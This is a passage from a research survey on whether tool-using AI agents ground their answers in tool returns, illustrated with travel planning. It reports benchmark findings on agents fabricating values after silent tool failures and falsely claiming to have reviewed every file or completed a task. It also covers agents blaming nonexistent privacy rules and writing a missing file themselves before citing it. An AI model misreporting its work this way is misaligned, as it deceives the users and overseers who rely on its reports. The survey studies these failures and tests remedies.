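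The fixed retrieval stage is probably the biggest obstacle to applying these rates to other agents, because a model could not search again after seeing what its queries had returned. In a separate test with template queries, six searches found all the necessary passages for only 57% of the questions. Some agents may have reported one firm's holding because it was the only one they had found. This is still a misreport, since they could have identified it as one firm's holding. But an agent that could keep searching might make this error less often. Each agent also answered each question only once, so we don't know how much its results vary from run to run.

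### Audits of agents with more freedom

In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) audited agents that could choose when and how to search. They gave 230 real financial requests to 18 combinations of model and harness, then had another model check each claim against the agent's full trace and, where necessary, against outside sources. The checking model agreed with financial experts 92% of the time on whether the trace supported a claim.

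*AgenticFinBench* counts a claim as hallucinated only if the trace doesn't support it and outside evidence contradicts it. By this definition, only 0.9% of GPT-6 Astra's responses contained a hallucination, but 14.8% of its claims were true without any support in its trace. In a travel plan, such claims would be prices or times that came from the model's memory and happened to be right.

In a comparison of three models on three harnesses, differences between harnesses accounted for 28.6% of the variation in true but ungrounded claims, while differences between models accounted for 8.8%. One reason may be that some harnesses led models to search less. Claude Opus 5.5 made no recorded tool call in 56.5% of its responses on one harness and in 5.7% on another. A grounding rate therefore describes a model together with its harness, and a travel company that puts the same model in its own app may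 get a very different rate.

Agents with more freedom can also contradict what their tools return. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was analysing the toy maker Pop Mart. One tool returned a report that the share price was down 18% for the year, and another returned a later price that implied a fall of about 17%. Kimi K3 wrote that the shares were up 16.6%. It may have lost a minus sign, since the size of the change is nearly right.

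Misplaced numbers are also common outside finance. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers by AI agents that had run their own scientific experiments. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 matched a number in the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another reported the comparison method's result as the new method's. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers had such a match.

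Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that most unsupported numbers are real numbers in the wrong place. I am less confident in this than in the NumTrace result, because the agents' files contained so many numbers that almost any value would match something. When the researchers altered reported values, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry in the files, so an invented number would usually have matched too. The swapped averages and methods look like real mix-ups, but another match paired a claimed multiplier of 1.57 with a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence. NumTrace mostly avoids this problem because its agents cite the line that each number came from.

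For legal agents, *LexAgentHallu* has a category for misreading a correct tool return, but its written results give no separate rate for it. The share of runs with at least one procedural error ranged from 46% to 93% across 18 agents, but that figure also covers poor planning, forgotten facts and wrong tool calls. The questions were also unusually hard, since the researchers kept a closed-ended question only if six models had failed it on all four attempts.

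### What the binding fields would mean in a travel plan

The fields that NumTrace checks have close counterparts in travel. Zhu and colleagues tested only financial filings, so the table below is an analogy rather than a finding.

| Field in NumTrace | Counterpart in a travel plan | Right number, wrong binding |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | which train, hotel or museum | one hotel's check-in time listed for another |
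| Period | day | Saturday's last bus listed for Sunday |
| Concept | travel mode | 15 minutes by bicycle listed as a walk |
| Scope | per person or per party | an €18 ticket for one adult listed as the price for a family |
| Scope | one way or return | a €45 one-way fare budgeted for the trip there and back |
| Unit | currency | 90 Swiss francs listed as €90 |

Some of these errors may be rarer in travel than in finance. The models received the Form 13F holdings without a unit, and the values were in thousands of dollars if the manager filed before 3 January 2023 and in dollars after that. A fare tool that returns "EUR" next to each price makes the unit much harder to get wrong. A travel mode or "per person" label in the same record should also help.

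The closest counterpart to a group total is probably the cost of a trip for several people. The agent has to find several records, work out which ones count, and avoid presenting part of the total as the whole. Nobody has run NumTrace's form of test on trip costs, but if agents do as badly at this as they did on group holdings, many trip budgets will be wrong even though every price in them is real.

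### From single values to whole plans

A traveller relies on the whole plan, so a low error rate per value can still mean that many plans contain an error. If a plan has n values, each is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is pⁿ. For a plan with 30 values:

- At 99% accuracy, 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74, so about 74% of plans are free of error.
- At 94% accuracy, 0.94³⁰ ≈ 0.16, so about 16% are.

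These accuracies are close to the value and binding pass rates of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. So a plan looks fairly safe if we check only the digits, but much less safe if we also check what they refer to. The result depends heavily on how difficult the values are. If we leave out the group totals and use Claude Opus 5.5's 2.7% error rate on the other questions, about 44% of plans would have no errors.

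The assumption of independence is doubtful because errors in a plan often have a common cause. In VeriTrip, for example, a train from the wrong date caused errors in seven cells. *LexAgentHallu* gives some evidence that different kinds of error also occur together. Mistakes about legal deadlines and mistakes about how to appeal occurred in the same run 2.8 times as often as expected by chance.

At 94% accuracy, a plan with 30 values has 1.8 wrong ones on average, whether or not the errors cluster. But if the errors are concentrated in fewer plans, more plans have none. Suppose 80% of plans are easy, with 99% accuracy, and 20% are hard, with 74%. The overall accuracy is still 94%, but about 59% of plans have no errors, compared with 16% if every value independently had a 94% chance of being right.

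Unless errors are assumed to be independent, the accuracy per value sets only wide limits on the share of plans that are free of error. At 99% accuracy, that share is between 70%, if no plan contains more than one error, and 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of plans. At 94% accuracy, it could be anywhere from 0% to 94%. Auditors therefore need to report how many plans contain an error as well as how many values are wrong.

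*AgenticFinBench* reports how many claims in its financial responses were hallucinated and how many responses contained a hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and harness, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, and 0.9% to 47.0% of responses contained at least one hallucination. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had one of the highest overall quality scores on one harness, yet 41.7% of its responses there contained a hallucinated claim.

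## Experiments in which the agent has no usable tool result

VeriTrip's scores can't show whether an agent filled in a value from memory or found it and misreported it. Experimenters can isolate the first case by making sure that no tool returns the value, so that any figure the agent gives is ungrounded.

An agent may lack a usable result because it never called the tool, the call failed with an error message, or the tool reported success but returned something empty, outdated, cut off or garbled. Agents usually report error messages honestly, but they do much worse when the trace contains no explicit sign of the failure.

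### When the agent never calls the tool

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran 13 models on simulated tools, such as a calendar and a weather service, and counted the runs in which an agent reported a tool's result although no tool had returned anything. The share was 0% for GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 42.5% for Hermes-3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. These are minimum figures because the counting rule missed roughly 30% of the cases a model judge flagged.

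The harness contributed a lot to this. It used a text format in which the model writes an "Action" line to call a tool and a "Final Answer" line when it has finished. Models often wrote both at once. For example, a model asked about the weather in Mumbai might write the call to the weather tool and put a temperature directly below it. The parser, the part of the harness that reads the model's output, gave priority to the final answer, so it ended the run without executing the call. The nine proprietary models had 469 runs without an executed tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written a call and an answer together. A model judge classified 272 of the 469 as fabricated. The rest included refusals and answers with unfilled placeholders.

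Both the model and the harness contribute to such an error. A stop sequence, which halts the model once it has written a call, would have let the harness run the tool and show the model the real temperature. But on the same harness, GPT-4o called a tool in all 50 of its runs and GPT-4.1-nano in 99% of its 200, so models differ in how readily they write ahead. Gurram also recommends structured tool calls, of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI document. With these, Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 93.5% of runs, up from 61% with the text format. He doesn't report how far the fabrication rate fell, but the 42.5% figure shouldn't be applied to a travel agent that uses structured calls.

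The simulated tools probably did not cause the fabrication. In a separate pilot, four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks with simulated and real tools, and the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

These fabrications are hard to spot without the trace. Three people labelled 100 answers using only a description of each task, and in eight cases the majority accepted a plausible result from a run that had executed no tool. A word-matching score did worse, rating Gemini 2.0 Flash correct on 63.4% of 306 tasks, while a program that checked the tool calls and the values they returned rated it correct on 5.6%.

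Structured calls don't guarantee that a model will look things up. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool, in fields such as finance and law. The models skipped the tool in 12% to 29% of cases. Soni had set the tool returns to differ from what a model was likely to remember, so answers from memory would usually count as wrong. The skip rate also includes answers that give no value, so it isn't a fabrication rate. Two more models, which Soni left out of the ranking, never made a valid call but sometimes began an answer with "Per" and a tool's name. For one of them, the parser may again have been at fault.

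The closest of these experiments to travel planning involves airline customer service. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had agents book, change and cancel flights with working tools. GPT-5 judged the runs and found that everything the agent reported as data came from the tool returns in 99% of its own runs, 91% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 45% of Mistral-Large-3's. Its own score may therefore be a little generous. Mistral-Large-3 invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details, but miscalculated refunds also lowered its score.

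### Claims about work the agent didn't do

An agent can also misreport what it looked up. For example, it might say in a travel plan that it checked the opening hours of all six stops when the trace contains only four queries.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured this kind of claim with file reviews. They asked twelve recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review collections of documents or code, and logged what each agent read. The tools worked, and the files were small enough to fit in each model's context. Yet in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file unread. The test was lenient, since a file counted as read if the agent saw a single line unique to it.

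The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews. In the 774 incomplete runs, the agents falsely claimed to have reviewed everything 52.8% of the time, did not mention that the review was incomplete 27.5% of the time, and admitted it 19.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5 misled the reader, by a false claim or by omission, in 59% of its incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 96%. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in 9.8% of its incomplete runs but did not mention that the review was incomplete in 65.9%.

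A faulty parser is an unlikely explanation because the eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own harnesses. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, though they didn't test this. OpenAI had already tried to correct false claims of this kind in its o3 model by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

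When the researchers required agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents, more reviews covered every file. But when a review was still incomplete, agents failed to disclose this 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

An agent that falsely claims a full review can hide real omissions. The researchers planted defects in the files, and agents that made this false claim missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted they had not opened every file missed 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

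The 67.9% is probably too high for a short trip plan. The study had only five scenarios, and its designers made the file collections large and nested because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An agent planning a six-stop trip has far fewer lookups to skip.

Agents also make false claims about their actions. Advani (2026, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*) found that in simulated customer service, the agent ended 45% to 48% of failed runs by claiming it had completed the task. The share was 3% in a telecom setting where the customer also had to take actions.

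### When the tool reports an error

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,024 test items in which the tool always fails. Each item asks for one exact value from a fictional internal system, such as an account balance or the status of a flight. The items cover 16 domains and eight types of failure. The harness forces the model to call the tool, and every retry returns the same unusable result. The main analysis excludes items that ask for something the tool was never meant to provide, which leaves 688.

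A model judge labelled an answer dishonest if it presented a value without a warning, or if it declined to give one for an invented reason, such as a privacy rule that doesn't exist. The label doesn't imply any intent to deceive.

In two of the eight failure types, the tool returns the status "error" and reports a server fault or a timeout. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave no dishonest answers on these 172 items when its prompt told it to base its answer on the tool return, though its true rate of dishonest answers could still be as high as about 2%.

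*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) appears at first to contradict this. The researchers wrote 100 tasks in which the model can see that a page hasn't loaded, an attachment is missing, a program has crashed, the system has denied access, or the data are out of date. Six models answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people annotated all 3,600 responses. With no special instructions about failure, 22.8% of responses claimed a success that hadn't happened, and 28.3% contained details the model couldn't have known.

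Most of these errors came from requests that put pressure on the model. The tasks were divided equally among requests that were neutral, suggested an expected answer, stressed urgency, forced a choice or pushed the model to conceal the failure. For the first three models tested, the rate of false success was 85.0% on the forced-choice tasks and near zero on the neutral, urgent and expected-answer ones. The overall rate for these models was 28.5%, so the rate on the concealment tasks must have been about 57%. Each group contains different tasks, so the wording of the requests may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, the near-zero rate on neutral requests fits the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

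After the lookup fails, a traveller might create this kind of pressure by insisting on a yes or no answer about whether a museum is open.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong after an error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into 30 multi-step tasks involving real files and databases, and ran four models on them 2,100 times. When the system denied permission to read a file, the agent gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 15.3% of runs, and reported the problem or gave no result in 78.1%. The 15.3% isn't directly comparable with the zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because these agents could look for another way to get the answer. The fabrication count also includes agents that found one and then made an ordinary mistake.

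An agent that continues without a usable tool result can produce its own evidence. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that gave confident answers even though their logs contained messages such as "No results found!" In the worst cases, the agent wrote the missing document itself, saved it under the requested filename, and then read and analysed it as if it had downloaded it. The invented values then appear in a tool return, because the file tool returned what the agent had written. Anyone checking a plan against its trace therefore has to find out where the file came from as well as what it contains.

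### When the tool reports success but returns nothing usable

The other six failure types in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* have the status "ok". The table gives the share of dishonest answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash under a neutral prompt and under one that told it to base its answer on the tool return. Each percentage comes from 86 items.

| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Prompt to rely on the tool |
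|---|---|---|
| Status "ok", value replaced by [REDACTED] | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Status "ok", value garbled | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", data stale or expired | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", required field missing | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", result empty | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Status "error", server fault | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Status "error", timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |
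| All items | 10.17% | 14.10% |

The overall rate of 14.10% depends on the mix of failures, and it rises to 18.8% if we count only the six silent types. A travel agent's rate in real use would depend on how often its tools fail and how many of those failures come with an error message.

The 45.3% for redacted values may sound worse than it is. An answer counts as dishonest if it simply passes on the placeholder, as in "The balance is [REDACTED]", and Sethi and colleagues don't say how many answers did this. Travellers are unlikely to mistake a placeholder for a fare. Stale data are more worrying because an outdated fare looks like a current one.

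The full set of tests used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. The researchers ran three more models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a few of the conditions. In all three, telling the model to rely on the tool return increased fabrication by 6 to 17 percentage points. The smaller models had higher fabrication rates.

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software package that supplies a harness and a ready-made prompt. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none specifies what the model should do when a tool fails. They tested three of these prompts and found dishonesty rates of 12.06% with smolagents, 13.41% with LlamaIndex and 24.67% with CrewAI, whose prompt has the most strongly worded demand for a final answer. The CrewAI and LlamaIndex tests replayed the tool return in a single turn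 and covered a different set of items, so their rates aren't strictly comparable with the 14.10%.

The researchers conclude that the models lack a named failure state. The prompt tells the model to answer but doesn't define an acceptable way to finish without an answer, so the model answers with whatever it has.

#### Empty results

An empty result can mean that there is nothing to find or that the lookup failed. If a timetable tool returns an empty list for Sunday, there may be no trains that day, or the database may have been down.

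Studies that treat this ambiguity differently get very different rates. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models empty, null, malformed or truncated results with a success status and classed 56.6% of the answers as fabrication. But Singh also counts it as fabrication when an agent reports "no transactions found" as if the tool had verified it. In one answer classed as fabrication, the agent said that no profile data seem to be available for a user. In another, classed as honest, the agent said that it was unable to retrieve the profile and that the data may not be available. Many readers would take these to mean much the same thing, so the 56.6% can't be used as a rate of invented values.

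Treating an empty result as a fact can still cause harm. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked a factory agent about defects at the bonding station. The agent searched for "BOND-1", an identifier it had made up, when the station's real identifier was S4. The search returned no rows, and the agent reported that quality at the station was excellent. The first mistake was in the call, but the agent made it worse by taking a search that matched nothing as evidence that there were no defects.

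In the travel benchmark *TREK* (2026), a third of the tasks are impossible, including 89 in which no flight connects two of the cities. For these tasks, the correct response is to refuse and give the right reason.

#### Truncated results

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, truncated results had a dishonest-answer rate of 3.5% under the main prompt, the lowest of any silent failure. Kaynar and colleagues found that partial results were the most dangerous fault, with wrong or unsupported answers in 38.3% of runs.

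The difference probably depends on whether the model can see that data is missing. In the first study it can, because the result breaks off before the requested value. In the second, the tool often returns only some of the rows, and those rows look complete. One agent reported a total revenue of 32,000 "across all rows" when the correct total was 48,750, because it had received only half the rows. The fault sometimes altered numbers in a web response instead, so part of the 38.3% reflects wrong values rather than missing ones.

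To check that the content of the result affected the agents' answers, Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault at the same point in the same tasks and varied only what the tool returned. Agents gave wrong or unsupported answers in 35.2% of runs after a partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after an explicit denial. For DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the four models, the rate was 25% after a partial result and 0% after a denial. The two rates were closer for the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, at 37% and 33%.

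Checking a plan against the trace may not reveal this kind of error. The agent correctly added up the rows it had received but wrongly claimed that they were all the rows. Similarly, a travel agent might receive the first 10 of 40 hotels and call the cheapest of those 10 the cheapest in town. The hotel and its price would both match the tool return, and only a count of the total results would expose the false claim.

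### Prompts that make failure an acceptable answer

If models fabricate because they have no approved way to report failure, giving them one should help. Sethi and colleagues told models to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before the answer, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool hadn't returned a usable value. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse.

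Instructions that told the agent to verify the result but named no alternative to answering worked less well. The rate fell to 4.51% when the verification instruction replaced the instruction to rely on the tool, and to 6.54% when it was added to that instruction.

These comparisons support the researchers' explanation but don't rule out others. The successful instruction also lists several kinds of bad result, including nulls, redacted placeholders and unreadable text, which closely match the failures in the test. It makes the model state a verdict before it writes any value, too. Either feature could account for part of the improvement.

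The status line helped less with the frameworks' own prompts. The rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt on half of the domains, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues tested a longer format, which they call an evidence contract, that requires the model to fill in four fields: STATUS, EVIDENCE, LIMITATION and NEXT ACTION. For a failed fare lookup, the model might state that the task is incomplete, that the fare service timed out, that it therefore can't give a price, and that the traveller could try again or check the operator's site. The researchers compared this format with a plain transparency instruction, which told the model not to claim anything it hadn't observed and to disclose the limitation. The table gives the rates of false success.

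| Model | No special instruction | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

The plain instruction was enough for some models but had little effect on Nemotron Super 3 and Ministral, whereas the contract worked for all six. Without special instructions, more capable models weren't more honest. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rate, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the lowest.

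The contract didn't make the responses less useful on these tasks. Annotators judged 74.9% of responses useful with no special instruction, 89.2% with the transparency instruction and 98.8% with the contract. However, the annotators could recognise the contract responses by their format, and the researchers report no second annotation to check the labels.

The more serious gap is that every task in this experiment involved a failure, as did every item in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, so neither study can show how often its remedy would lead a model to withhold a good value. A planner that labels even correct timetables FAILED would be rated honest in these tests, although it would be useless to a traveller. Repeating the experiments with half of the tools working would measure how often models withhold good values.

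A prompt can help only if the model notices that something is missing. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Wrong or unsupported answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from about 15% to 6% after a denied permission. After partial results, the rate barely changed, going from 38% to 40%. Reasoning before each action seemed to help agents notice missing data, since removing it raised the rate after partial results from 38% to 52%.

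Some instructions lead agents to replace one false report with another. When Singh added a standard sentence about protecting privacy and data security, the share of answers that blamed a nonexistent policy for a failed lookup rose from 0.25% to 3.95%. Most of these answers concerned medical records. An agent could likewise tell a traveller that privacy rules prevent access to a booking when the booking system is down, and the traveller would have no reason to try again later.

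Developers can also have the harness turn silent failures into declared ones before the model sees them, which Sethi and colleagues suggest but haven't tested. If a fare tool returned the status "ok" with no price, the harness would pass on a "price unavailable" error. Simple code can catch a null, a placeholder or a missing field. It can catch stale data only if the tool returns a date, and a shortened list only if the tool returns the total number of results.

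## Experiments in which the tool returns a wrong value

A value in the plan that matches the tool's output may still have come from the model's memory. To test this, researchers change the value the tool returns, keep everything else the same, and check whether the value in the plan changes to match.

### Changing one value and rerunning the request

Suppose a traveller leaves a museum at 17:30 for a restaurant. The route tool returns 25 minutes by metro, and the plan puts dinner at 18:00. An experimenter repeats the request with the same model and harness, and changes only the travel time the route tool returns, to 55 minutes. Leaving at 17:30, the traveller can't arrive before 18:25, so a plan that depends on the returned value has to move dinner or end the museum visit earlier.

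| Plan after the change | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| "55 minutes", dinner at 18:30 | the text and the schedule both depend on the return |
| "55 minutes", dinner still at 18:00 | the model copied the number but didn't plan with it |
| "25 minutes", dinner still at 18:00 | neither the text nor the schedule follows the return |
| no ride time given, dinner at 18:30 | the schedule depends on the return, although the plan doesn't cite it |

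A check that only compares numbers with the trace would pass the plan that copies 55 but keeps dinner at 18:00, even though the traveller would be 25 minutes late.

Because a model's output varies from run to run, the experimenter needs several runs with each return. The effect of the return on the text is then

D = P(plan has 55 | tool returned 55) − P(plan has 55 | tool returned 25)

D is close to 1 if the model takes the duration from the tool and close to 0 if it ignores the tool. The new value must also be consistent with the other returned values. If a timetable tool still lists a metro leaving at 17:30 and arriving at 17:55, an agent that keeps using 25 minutes may have taken that figure from the timetable rather than from memory.

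To test whether a plan depends on the value a tool returned, an experimenter can substitute any value, true or false, that the model wouldn't have written anyway. Most published experiments inject false values because they test whether agents can resist a bad tool.

There seems to be no published experiment that replaces a tool's value with a wrong one in an itinerary task and checks whether the schedule changes. The evidence comes from factual questions, document summaries and mathematics.

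### How often agents adopt a wrong return

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with a web search, a code executor and a sub-agent, which is a second language model that does part of the work. They altered the returns in several ways:

- For 418 factual questions, a model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. If the question was who is chancellor of Germany, the results might name a former chancellor, an invented person, or "11", the answer to an unrelated question.
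- The sub-agent summarised papers and novels. The researchers replaced one main claim in its summary with a false one, or added a false claim and left the rest alone.
- The code executor did arithmetic. The researchers multiplied or divided its output by a factor of up to 2 for plausible errors and up to 101 for large ones, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

Among runs in which a tool returned the false content, the *adoption rate* is the share whose final answer contains it. An agent that doesn't know the answer has little choice but to trust its tool, so a high adoption rate is not necessarily a fault. The researchers therefore also report an *override rate*, the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

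| Tool | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate | Lowest override rate | Highest override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 21.3% | GPT-5.4-nano, 76.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% | Gemma 4 31B, 14.1% | Gemma 4 12B, 49.0% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% | Muse Glimmer 30B, 4.7% | GPT-5.4-nano, 60.2% |

The table covers the plausible search and arithmetic errors and the replaced claims. Agents adopted unrelated search answers such as "11" much less often than plausible ones, in 12.6% of cases, but adopted 24.5% of the large arithmetic errors.

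Being good at arithmetic didn't keep a model from accepting a wrong result from a tool. GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 94% of the problems unaided, but when the code executor returned a plausible wrong number, GPT-5.4-nano gave up a correct answer 60.2% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 7.1% of the time.

Whether a model adopts a wrong value also depends on how the value reaches it. In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2% of the wrong results from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs in the request. The model's access to the tool also differed between the two conditions, so the label "tool result" may not fully explain the gap.

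Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Their adoption rates were between 49% and 59%, and their override rates between 33% and 40%. With so few questions, the margins of error are wide (14% to 55% for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate), but wrong values clearly affected these models too. The test didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the newest models in the financial audits.

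It isn't clear that stronger models defer less to their tools. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave small Qwen2.5 models a tool that classifies documents, and agreement with the tool rose from 60% to 98% as model size grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer wrong values, though not with every tool. Agreement may have risen among the Qwen2.5 models because the smallest ones were still poor at using a tool at all.

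The search test was harder than ordinary web search, where pages often give different answers. The rewriting removed the correct answer from every result, so searching again couldn't recover it. A timetable service is more like the experiment, since it usually returns the same answer each time.

Adoption rose with how quickly a fact changes, from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for fast-changing ones. This may be the most relevant detail for travel, where fares and departure times change often and models rarely know them. A travel agent would therefore probably follow its tools more often than these averages suggest, which would improve grounding but expose the traveller to any error in the data.

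### Making the agent check

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, tested whether a checking step helps. They gave 31 mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and replaced at most one tool result per problem with a plausible wrong one. Under the mandatory policy, the harness prompted the agent to review its reasoning, tool use and answer before submitting again. Under the optional policies, the agent could have a fresh copy of the model review a result, or check it by a different operation, such as substituting a root back into the equation.

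| Policy | Haiku 4.5, correct returns | Haiku 4.5, one wrong return | Sonnet 5, correct returns | Sonnet 5, one wrong return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking step | 100% | 72.4% | 100% | 81.5% |
| Mandatory review | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 96.7% | 79.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Optional different method | 96.6% | 79.3% | 100% | 84.6% |

The optional checks had little effect, largely because the agents rarely called them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 problems with a wrong return value and the different-method checker in 19 of 55. When they called either one, the final answer was right in 25 of 26 cases, though they may have done so mainly when the error was obvious.

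Under the mandatory review, each model treated a valid return as unreliable in one of the 31 problems with correct returns (3.2%). This did not make either model's final answer wrong. Neither model did this under the optional policies.

The perfect scores probably wouldn't carry over to a travel planner. The problems were easy enough to solve without a tool. When a tool gave 88/5 as the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3, Sonnet 5 worked out that the answer was 16. An agent can't work out when a train leaves, and can at most notice an inconsistency, such as a 25-minute duration next to departure and arrival times 55 minutes apart. The fault was also temporary, so agents that repeated the call got the right value, as happened in 11 of the 55 mandatory-review runs with a wrong return. A timetable with an outdated entry would return the same wrong time again.

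### Where the process goes wrong

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) disturbed one part of a tool call at a time to find where agents go wrong. Seven models succeeded on 97.9% of undisturbed tasks. They succeeded on 91.8% when the researchers altered the tools' names and descriptions, 77.3% when they made the user's request less clear, 68.8% when they simulated problems such as timeouts, and 45.5% when they altered the tool's output.

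The models were much better at choosing a tool under difficult conditions than at dealing with a damaged result. In almost all the failures with altered output, the model first went wrong when it interpreted that output. The best model on these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded 56.8% of the time.

The 45.5% is not a grounding rate, because a model had to recover the original answer from the altered output to succeed, and one that faithfully repeated an altered value would fail. Some tasks may also have been impossible. The hardest alteration removed evidence from the tool's output, and a human reviewer could recover at least part of the answer in only 68% of a sample of those cases. The benchmark's 40 simulated tools include a group for routes and times, which is the closest these experiments come to travel data, but the main scores pool all 16 tools used in the test.

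### When the model keeps its own answer

The opposite failure is to receive a correct value and write something else. ToolFailBench also measures this, because Soni made the returned values differ from what a model would probably remember. Of the 19 models, 17 called the tool and then failed to use the returned value in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks. The other two, both older Llama models, did so in 11.2% and 30.4% of tasks.

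Those percentages include tasks in which the model never called the tool and so had no value to ignore. Among tasks with a call, the rates are about 0.8% to 7.2% for the 17 models and 15% and 38% for the two Llama models. The label doesn't prove that the model answered from memory, since an answer that left out the value for any other reason would also get the label.

In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in the same models. They asked each model a factual question without a tool, then asked it again with a tool return they knew to be right or wrong. The four main models were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

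| Model's own answer | Tool return | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases |
| right | wrong | kept their own answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases |
| wrong | wrong | repeated the tool in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases |

When the tool was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the models failed to follow the tool in 7% to 14% of cases. They were far more likely to accept a wrong return than to reject a right one. The researchers had required the models to give a best guess from memory, so some of the correct answers they gave up may have been little more than guesses. A model with 70 billion parameters behaved similarly, keeping its correct answer 21% of the time when the tool was wrong.

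Models seem more likely to reject a tool's result when they have worked out an answer themselves. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open mathematics models that write and run code as they reason. In every combination of four models and four problem sets, at least 15% of the wrong answers came from ignoring a correct tool result. In one case the code returned the correct value, 17, but the model gave the answer from its own reasoning, 18.

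These models had some reason to doubt the tool's results, because the tool was running code they had written themselves, which could contain bugs. So the researchers had the harness prompt a model to accept the output if it had assigned high probabilities to the tokens of its code, and to think again otherwise. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. A travel-booking agent has similar reason to doubt a timetable result when it may have queried the wrong date.

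In a small example from medical research in *MetaRigor* (2026), an agent grading the evidence in reviews of clinical trials called a calculator eight times. All eight results were correct and reached the model, but it replaced four of them with wrong labels in its final text. For one stroke outcome, it changed "serious" to "not serious" after considering only one of the two relevant criteria. Eight calls from a single run are too few to estimate a general rate.

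An earlier workshop paper, *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025), found much higher rates, with a "memory bias" of 41.9% and a "tool bias" of 41.7% for GPT-4o. The paper defines memory bias as the chance that a model goes with its memory when the tool is right, but later describes it as a general tendency to rely on memory. For one model, memory bias equals overall accuracy, so the figures may not measure what the definition describes.

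### Grounded and wrong

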